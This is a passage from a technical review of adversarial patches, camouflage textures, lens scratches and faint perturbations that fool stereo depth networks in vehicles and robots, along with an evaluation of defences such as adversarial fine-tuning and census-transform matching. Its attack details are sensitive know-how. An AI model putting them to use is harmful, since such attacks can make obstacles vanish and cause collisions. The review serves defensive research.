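The best patterns gave D1 errors of 62% to 90% inside the patch, depending on the network. When the researchers tested them on other networks, the error exceeded 50% in 60% of the pairings and never fell below 10%. Most of the patterns had repeated blocks, many holes and sharp edges. The researchers say all nine share these features, but their list includes two patterns without holes, one without repetition and one with slight blur.

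Repeated blocks look alike at many shifts, and holes break up the smooth surface that matching methods are designed for. Three conventional algorithms, which use no neural network, also produced badly distorted disparities on such a patch. PatchHunter therefore makes the matching problem harder. Faint noise, by contrast, leaves the correct match in the images on well-textured surfaces, but the network fails to find it.

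For a real-world test, the researchers placed patches of about 0.8 by 1.2 metres in front of a small robotic vehicle with two cameras 30 centimetres apart. They ran two recent networks, Mocha and Monster, on the recordings. These are the D1 errors inside the patch:

| Distance | PatchHunter pattern | Pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 m | 90.7% | 44.3% |
| 4 to 6 m | 67.2% | 7.2% |
| 6 to 8 m | 37.3% | 3.9% |
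| 8 to 10 m | 22.3% | 8.2% |

The pattern works best at close range, when a car has little time left to brake. A car at 36 km/h covers 4 metres in 0.4 seconds, so it would have to brake using measurements taken from farther away, which are mostly correct. The scores also lack an independent reference because the vehicle had no laser scanner. Instead, the researchers filled the patch with a conspicuous plain colour in the image files and treated the network's output for that version as the truth.

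*DepthVanish* has the more dangerous aim of making a nearby object look far away. It reports that repetition alone has almost no effect on the estimated distance. RAFT-Stereo placed a patch of repeated texture at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. With regular gaps between the blocks in both directions, the estimate doubled to 14.1 metres. The paper then optimises the texture and the gaps together, with penalties that favour large areas of black and white.

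In KITTI images edited to show the finished patch 5 metres away, RAFT-Stereo's average disparity error was 66 pixels. The true disparity at that distance is about 78 pixels. If all the errors made the patch look too far away, its estimated disparity averaged about 12 pixels, which corresponds to 33 metres.

The printed version was weaker. The researchers photographed it with one phone, first from the left position and then from the right, and they attribute the weaker result to this imprecise method and to changes in lighting. They also tested it on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera. The published depth images show a clear disturbance, but the paper reports no error figures for that camera.

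### A whole car in camouflage

A flat patch loses its effect when a camera sees it from the side. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, published in March 2026, therefore covers an entire car with a computed texture. The method renders the car once from each camera's position, so the texture shifts between the left and right views as it would on a real car. It then adjusts the texture until the network assigns the upper and lower parts of the car the same depth as the background next to them.

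The researchers tested five networks in a driving simulator, including PSMNet, RAFT-Stereo and CREStereo. Between 57% and 79% of the car's pixels differed clearly in depth from the background when the car had ordinary paint, compared with only 6% to 8% when it had the camouflage texture. When the researchers connected the networks to Apollo, an open-source driving system, the simulated vehicle hit the camouflaged car in 62% to 76% of runs but never hit the one with ordinary paint.

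This is the strongest published result for making an object vanish from stereo depth. The texture also transferred reasonably well, as the version computed for PSMNet left 13% of the car's pixels distinct on RAFT-Stereo. In the physical test, which used a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale and two iPhones, the texture reduced the share of distinct pixels from 40–56% to below 10%. But at that scale, KITTI's 54-centimetre distance between cameras shrinks to 1.8 centimetres, which is hard to achieve with two phones side by side. A full-size car in traffic would be a much better test.

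### A scratch in front of one camera

An attacker who tampers with a camera doesn't have to make the same change in both views. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, studied scratches on a lens cover that turn bright lights, such as headlights, into streaks across the image. Most of their experiments concern depth from a single camera, but one used an Intel RealSense stereo camera. They covered one of its two cameras with scratched glass and left the other clean. In the area of the streak, the device showed a solid surface about 2 metres away, although the true distance was 21 metres.

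The second camera did not prevent the error, because the streak appears in only one image and has no true match in the other. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one scene. Without a comparison to an ordinary scratch, it also doesn't show that the shape of the scratch mattered. The effect depends on a bright light as well. In the single-camera tests, the same kind of cover changed the estimated distance by less than 2% on average when the lights were off. The streak may be plainly visible, but someone checking the images could mistake it for glare from a worn lens.

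### How practical is the threat?

Wong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their attacks are not feasible in practice. Attackers rarely have full access to a network, the iterative attacks are too slow to run live, and autonomous vehicles usually have other sensors that measure distance.

Universal perturbations, computed in advance on a publicly available network, weaken the first two arguments. Berger and colleagues therefore regard them as a possible concern and suggest making the pattern into a filter for the camera lens. Such a filter would add faint noise to the images without access to the software.

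No one seems to have built such a filter for a stereo system. The earlier work that He and colleagues review includes translucent lens stickers that fool object-recognition networks and an extra optical element that distorts depth estimates from a single camera, but none of it reproduces universal stereo noise.

Focus is a serious obstacle. A filter directly in front of a lens is far too close to be sharp. He and colleagues used a lens with a focal length of 8.5 millimetres and an aperture of f/2.8, focused at 3 metres, and the scratch was 13 millimetres from the lens opening. Their formula for the width of the blur is

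c = A × |z_f − z_s| / z_s

where A is the width of the aperture (3.0 millimetres), z_f is the distance from the lens to the sensor (8.5 millimetres), and z_s is the distance at which the scratch would be in focus (24.6 millimetres). The result is about 2 millimetres. On a sensor about a centimetre wide, every point on the filter would spread over a fifth of the image.

The pattern by Berger and colleagues repeats ten times across the image, so each blurred point would cover about two whole tiles, and the fine detail would average out to an almost even grey. A scratch avoids this problem because a headlight is bright enough to leave a visible streak even when blurred. An attacker might still find a coarser pattern that survives the blur, or take the camera apart and put the filter next to the sensor.

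For now, an attacker can add imperceptible noise only by changing pixels on their way from the camera to the network. The PatchHunter study cites a hacker who, in 2021, extracted the inputs and outputs of a Tesla's depth network. That access would help someone design a patch but wouldn't let them add noise. Someone who can change the pixels could also freeze the video or replace the disparity map. Faint noise has an advantage over these attacks only if a person or a program checks the images. I think Wong and colleagues were right that the practical danger is small, but the need to change the pixels is a better reason than the computing time.

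Their argument about other sensors is plausible but largely untested for stereo. A laser scanner could reveal that a surface is false, although some robots and phones have only cameras. He and colleagues note that the effect on a combined estimate depends on how much weight the system gives to the damaged camera, which they leave for later work. The camouflaged car comes closest to testing this, because the researchers combined several perception outputs before passing them to Apollo's planner. The paper's main text doesn't name the sensors, so it's unclear whether a laser scanner would have prevented the collisions.

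## What makes a stereo network harder to fool?

Adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise, so an obvious defence is to blur the images before they enter the network. Wong and colleagues tried this with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter at several strengths. Blurring increased the errors on both perturbed and clean images.

A light blur probably removes too little of the perturbation. If the noise varied independently from pixel to pixel, a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel would shrink it to 35% of its size. At a budget of 0.02, about 0.007 would remain, and a perturbation of 0.005 is enough to make most of PSMNet's scored pixels wrong. The blur also removes fine texture that the network needs for matching.

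Smoothing the features inside the network hardly works better than smoothing its input. When Lao and colleagues smoothed PSMNet's feature vectors, the D1 error fell only from 97.33% to 96.61% under a one-step attack at 0.02, and it rose slightly under PGD at 0.002.

### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a network's training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, with the correct disparity map as the target for both. Wong and colleagues did this with one-step perturbations, then attacked the fine-tuned networks in two ways. They reused the old perturbations, computed on the original network, and they computed new ones on the fine-tuned network. These are the D1 errors, in percent, under one-step attacks at 0.02:

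| Network | Budget in training | Old perturbations | New perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.02 | 2.74 | 13.84 |
| PSMNet | 0.002 | 27.03 | 23.74 |
| DeepPruner | 0.02 | 3.33 | 21.39 |
| DeepPruner | 0.002 | 17.99 | 13.01 |

Fine-tuning reduced PSMNet's error from 97.33% to 2.74% on the old perturbations, which were computed from the gradient of the original network. An attacker with full access would compute new perturbations for the fine-tuned network, so the 13.84% error on those is the better measure of robustness.

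Even that figure is weak evidence, because it comes from a one-step attack. Fine-tuning on one-step perturbations can reduce the training error by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image no longer points towards the most harmful change. The one-step attack then fails, but an attack with many small steps may still succeed.

The networks trained at 0.002 show a possible sign of this. New perturbations computed from the fine-tuned network's own gradient did less damage to them than old ones. Wong and colleagues think training with small perturbations teaches a network the underlying pattern without changing it much. That may be true, but the result also means the gradient was a poor guide to what harms these networks at 0.02. A 40-step attack would be a much better test.

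Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo for 20 epochs on perturbations from three steps of PGD, then attacked them with 20 steps at a budget of 0.03, perturbing each view separately. Fine-tuning reduced PSMNet's average error under attack from 91.08 to 1.06 pixels, GANet's from 23.75 to 1.05, and LEAStereo's from 14.71 to 1.30. It can therefore protect a network from iterative attacks as well as one-step attacks.

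They also compared one-step and three-step attacks for training a variant of their network that uses learned features for matching. Under a 20-step attack with equal changes in both views, the variant's average error was 2.13 pixels without fine-tuning, 0.86 after fine-tuning with one-step attacks and 0.79 with three-step attacks. So one-step training produced real robustness, at least against this weaker kind of attack.

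These results look better than they are because Cheng and colleagues attacked the same KITTI 2015 images they had used for fine-tuning. When they repeated the equal-change attack on KITTI 2012, much, but not all, of the protection carried over to the new images. At 0.03, the attack raised the share of pixels where the fine-tuned PSMNet's error exceeded 3 pixels from 0.66% to 1.40% on KITTI 2015, and from 3.03% to 6.72% on KITTI 2012.

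A network protected against one kind of attack can become more vulnerable to another. Cheng and colleagues' faint 40 × 40 patches raised the original PSMNet's average error by 0.52 pixels and the fine-tuned version's by 0.86 pixels. GANet and LEAStereo also became more vulnerable to these patches.

Fine-tuning on universal perturbations leaves an even wider gap between old and new attacks. Berger and colleagues added each network's universal pattern to its training images half of the time. The D1 errors, in percent, at 0.02 were:

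| Network | Before fine-tuning | Old pattern | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 48.43 | 3.62 | 25.54 |
| DeepPruner | 52.74 | 2.83 | 31.54 |
| PSMNet | 87.72 | 2.96 | 35.75 |

A network can learn to ignore one fixed pattern without becoming robust to others. Fine-tuning still helped somewhat against patterns from other networks. With AANet's original pattern, DeepPruner's error was 52.66% before fine-tuning and 11.32% after.

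### Does fine-tuning make clean results worse?

Wong and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, while Cheng and colleagues report that PSMNet's average error rose from 0.28 to 0.46 pixels, an increase of almost two thirds. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Wong and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | one step, budget up to 0.02 | three steps of PGD |
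| Test images | 40 held-out pairs, at about half width | 200 pairs, also used for fine-tuning |
| Comparison | network fine-tuned on clean images | original network |
| Increase in errors above 3 pixels | about 0.4 percentage points at most (D1) | 0.5 percentage points (Bad 3.0) |
| Increase in errors above 1 pixel | not reported | 6.0 percentage points (Bad 1.0) |

The two studies disagree mostly because they use different scores. When both count errors above 3 pixels, they find nearly the same loss. Cheng and colleagues' larger loss consists mainly of errors between 1 and 3 pixels, which D1 doesn't count but which matter for distant points. The 3-pixel threshold is looser on Wong and colleagues' smaller images, so their score could leave out even more.

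The stronger training attack probably explains some of the loss too. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison of training attacks, the clean error rose from 0.38 pixels to 0.44 with one-step training, 0.45 with three steps and 0.52 with nine. After the same number of epochs, training with nine steps gave no lower error under attack than training with three.

The original networks may have partly memorised the test images, and fine-tuning may have undone some of this, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues' own network also got worse on KITTI 2012, which it had not trained on, with its average error rising from 0.46 to 0.56 pixels. Adversarial fine-tuning seems to make networks somewhat less precise, though it rarely causes large errors on clean images.

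### Changing the design

Berger and colleagues looked for a way to protect stereo networks without training them on perturbed images. Their comparison of the three networks had suggested that explicit matching and deformable convolutions make a network harder to fool.

A deformable filter may learn to move its sampling points to places that resemble its centre, and so skip features that the perturbation has made dissimilar.

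They retrained PSMNet with these components and computed a new universal pattern for each version. The D1 errors at 0.02 were:

| Network | D1 error |
|---|---|
| PSMNet | 87.72% |
| PSMNet with 6 deformable convolutions | 66.10% |
| PSMNet with 25 deformable convolutions | 52.10% |
| PSMNet with 25 deformable convolutions and explicit matching | 39.47% |
| PSMNet, fine-tuned on universal patterns | 35.75% |
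| PSMNet with both components, also fine-tuned | 33.85% |

The version with both components is the same as DeepPruner with 25 deformable convolutions. Ordinary DeepPruner, which has explicit matching but not these convolutions, had an error of 52.74%. Either component alone therefore lowered the error to about 52%, and combining them lowered it further. Conversely, removing AANet's deformable convolutions raised its error from 48.43% to 54.32%.

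The design changes are almost as effective as fine-tuning and add little work to ordinary training. They also reduced errors from common image faults such as noise, blur and compression by about 70% on average, which helps even when there is no attacker. Adversarial error fell from 87.72% to 39.47%, a reduction of 55%, although the paper's abstract gives it as up to 60.5%. The higher number is probably the share of pixels that remained correct (100% minus 39.47%).

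These components don't stop a stronger attack. AANet has both, yet a 40-step attack tailored to each stereo pair still made about 87% of its scored pixels wrong. The offsets of a deformable convolution also depend on the perturbed features, so an attacker with full access can influence where the filter samples. Berger and colleagues found better resistance to a fixed pattern, including patterns from another network.

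### Matching on comparisons instead of features

Cheng and colleagues changed the design more radically, with the network mentioned earlier that matches on the census transform. In their 3 × 3 example, the centre value is 64, and each neighbour gets a 1 if it is at least as bright and a 0 if it is darker:

| Row | Grey levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 124, 74, 32 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Middle | 124, 64 (centre), 18 | 1, centre, 0 |
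| Bottom | 157, 116, 84 | 1, 1, 1 |

Making the whole window brighter changes none of these results, which is why engineers already used the method for cameras with different exposures.

A faint perturbation can reverse a result only if the two pixels are already similar. An attacker can raise one by ε and lower the other by ε, so the result is safe whenever

|neighbour − centre| > 2ε

At a budget of 0.03, 2ε is about 15 grey levels. In the example, only the neighbour with the value 74 is close enough to the centre's value, so the attacker can reverse one result out of eight. On a smooth road or in the sky, where all the pixels in a window have similar values, the attacker can reverse any of the results.

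The full network uses windows from 3 to 11 pixels wide, which give nine matching costs for every candidate disparity. It aggregates these costs and the learned context with 3D convolutions. Under the attack with separate changes at 0.03, its average error on KITTI 2015 was 1.81 pixels, while the error for LEAStereo, the best of the undefended networks it was compared with, was 14.71.

Other networks had lower errors after fine-tuning, down to 1.05 pixels, but they were tested on images they had trained on. Fine-tuning the census network as well reduced its error to 0.88 pixels. On KITTI 2012, under equal changes at 0.03, the census network without fine-tuning and PSMNet with fine-tuning both had an average error of 1.37 pixels.

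The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On the official KITTI 2015 test, 2.39% of the census network's pixels were wrong, compared with 2.32% for PSMNet and 1.65% for LEAStereo. It also generalized better to unfamiliar images. After training only on Scene Flow, it had an average error of 1.26 pixels on KITTI 2015, while PSMNet's was 6.89.

How much of the robustness comes from the census transform itself? Cheng and colleagues swapped the matching method and kept the rest of the network. These are the results on KITTI 2015 under equal changes at 0.03:

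| Matching method | Average error (pixels) | Errors above 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 2.13 | 15.23% |
| Differences in brightness | 2.30 | 18.20% |
| Census transform, one window size | 1.88 | 7.22% |
| Census transform, nine window sizes | 0.88 | 3.75% |

PSMNet's average error under the same attack was 29.05 pixels. The version with learned features had an error almost 14 times smaller, and the census transform reduced it by a further factor of 2.4. So most of the advantage over PSMNet must come from other differences in design or training, which the paper doesn't identify.

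Plain differences in brightness, another hand-designed method, gave no advantage over learned features. The census transform differs in that it reduces each comparison to 0 or 1. This makes its output hard to change, but it also makes the transform hard to attack with gradients, so a test has to separate these two effects.

### Blocked gradients

The census transform has no usable gradient, so an attack that follows gradients can fail even if a harmful perturbation exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many defences for image classifiers had only hidden the gradient in this way, and that they failed against attacks that worked around it.

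Cheng and colleagues recognised the risk. Without a workaround, the version of their network that lacks learned context can't be attacked with gradients at all. They therefore replaced the comparison with a smooth function:

sigmoid(C × (neighbour − centre)), with C = 100,000

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1, and with such a large C it does so almost as abruptly as the original comparison. (The printed formula puts C outside the function, but the text says that it multiplies the inputs.)

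They measured the difference on Scene Flow, with equal changes in both views. The table shows average errors in pixels:

| Network and attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Census network, gradients blocked | 2.25 | 5.79 |
| Census network, smooth approximation | 9.87 | 20.74 |
| Best undefended rival | 11.52 | 22.30 |

The census network seemed about five times as robust as the best rival at 0.03 when its gradients were blocked, but this advantage almost disappeared with the approximation. When the attack also could not change the hidden parts of the right image, the census network did slightly worse than LEAStereo, with an error of 11.70 pixels against 9.32.

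The network may have done so much better on KITTI because the approximation still blocked most of the gradient there. The approximation is so steep that its slope is usable only where two pixels are almost identical. Camera noise makes such pairs less common in photographs like KITTI's than in rendered images, where smooth surfaces can have nearly identical values. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

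A better attack would run the network with the exact comparison but compute the gradient with a much gentler slope, spread over about 15 grey levels. Until that attack is tested, 1.81 pixels is best read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. The 2ε rule is sound, but it guarantees only individual comparisons, not the disparity map.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Lao and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence that works on existing networks without retraining. It shifts both images by up to two pixels in each direction, which gives 25 copies of each view. PSMNet extracts features from every copy. The method then shifts these features back into place and averages them before building the cost volume. The scene's features should agree after realignment, while the disturbances from the perturbation should partly cancel.

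If the 25 disturbances were unrelated, averaging would shrink them to a fifth of their size. But in an image classifier, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. With a correlation of 0.3, the disturbance would shrink only to

√(1/25 + 24/25 × 0.3) ≈ 0.57

of its original size. The results for PSMNet likewise show a partial benefit:

| Attack | Defence | Average error (pixels) | D1 error |
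|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 0.02 | none | 14.83 | 97.33% |
| One step, 0.02 | shifted copies | 9.22 | 94.61% |
| PGD, 0.005 | none | 63.97 | 85.31% |
| PGD, 0.005 | shifted copies | 17.98 | 71.09% |
| PGD, 0.005 | random noise | 11.06 | 69.85% |

The paper's headline 71.9% reduction in error is in the average error under PGD at 0.005, and most of the scored pixels were still wrong. In the same setting, randomised smoothing (the last row) reduced the average error by 83%, but the shifted copies did better at larger budgets.

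Lao and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it, but only on image classifiers, and no such result exists for stereo. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the defence raised one network's accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.37% to 55.17%. When the attacker took all the shifts into account, accuracy was 52.39%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Lao and colleagues count the 10.6 gigabytes of memory that this attack needs as an advantage for the defender, but even the 2017 graphics card that Wong and colleagues used has 11 gigabytes.

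Another approach is purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before the images reach the network. Diffusion-based purification adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean image. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) notes that uniform noise also damages normal pixels, and proposes adding more noise where the classifier focuses and less elsewhere. That study did test its defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind.

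Such tests can greatly change the result. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, was originally reported to be 71.29% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. A later evaluation lowered this to 51.13%, and a stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83%. That attack follows the gradient through the whole purification process and averages over many random runs.

These purification results are all for image classifiers. In stereo, a generative model that reconstructs each view separately could invent slightly different texture in the two images. This would hardly affect a classifier, but a stereo network might match the invented details, so a purifier for stereo would probably have to process both views together.

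Features from large single-image networks are a third possibility. They help FoundationStereo, by Wen and colleagues, on unfamiliar scenes, but accuracy on new scenes doesn't imply resistance to an attacker. The nearest evidence concerns Monster, which also uses depth estimated from a single image. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, the best visible pattern made Monster wrong at 74.8% of the pixels inside the patch, the second-lowest figure among nine networks. The search used Monster's own output, so the attack took these features into account. The extra features may help a little against patches, but this result is weak evidence about faint noise.

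The consistency check mentioned earlier, which compares the left image with the right one shifted by the disparity map, could catch large errors on textured surfaces. In the foliage example, unrelated positions differ by about 34 grey levels on average. At a budget of 0.02, an attacker can change the average difference between matched positions by at most about 10 levels, so a wrong match would still differ by at least 24. A correct match with 2 levels of camera noise would differ by at most 12. A threshold of 18 would separate wrong matches from correct ones, even if the attacker knew about the check.

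This protection works only in strongly textured regions. An attacker could still falsify the sky or the road, where a wrong match looks as good as the right one, and errors of about a pixel might pass the check. Regions hidden from one camera and reflections would also cause false alarms on ordinary images. The check can reject a disparity but can't supply the right one. Nobody appears to have tested it on stereo networks under imperceptible perturbations, whether or not the attacker knows about it.

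Only a certificate could guarantee in advance that a stereo network will withstand an informed attacker, and stereo networks still lack one. Zhang and Frank describe certification as under-explored for networks that output numbers. Lao and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to PSMNet, but they only measured its error under particular attacks, and those measurements don't amount to a certificate.

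Certificates from randomised smoothing also have a small chance of being wrong, because they rely on a limited number of noisy samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that using fewer samples to save time leads to either more false guarantees or more missed ones. The problem is worse for disparity maps because they contain so many values. A map of 256 by 640 pixels has 163,840, so a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee at each pixel could mean about 160 false guarantees in every map.
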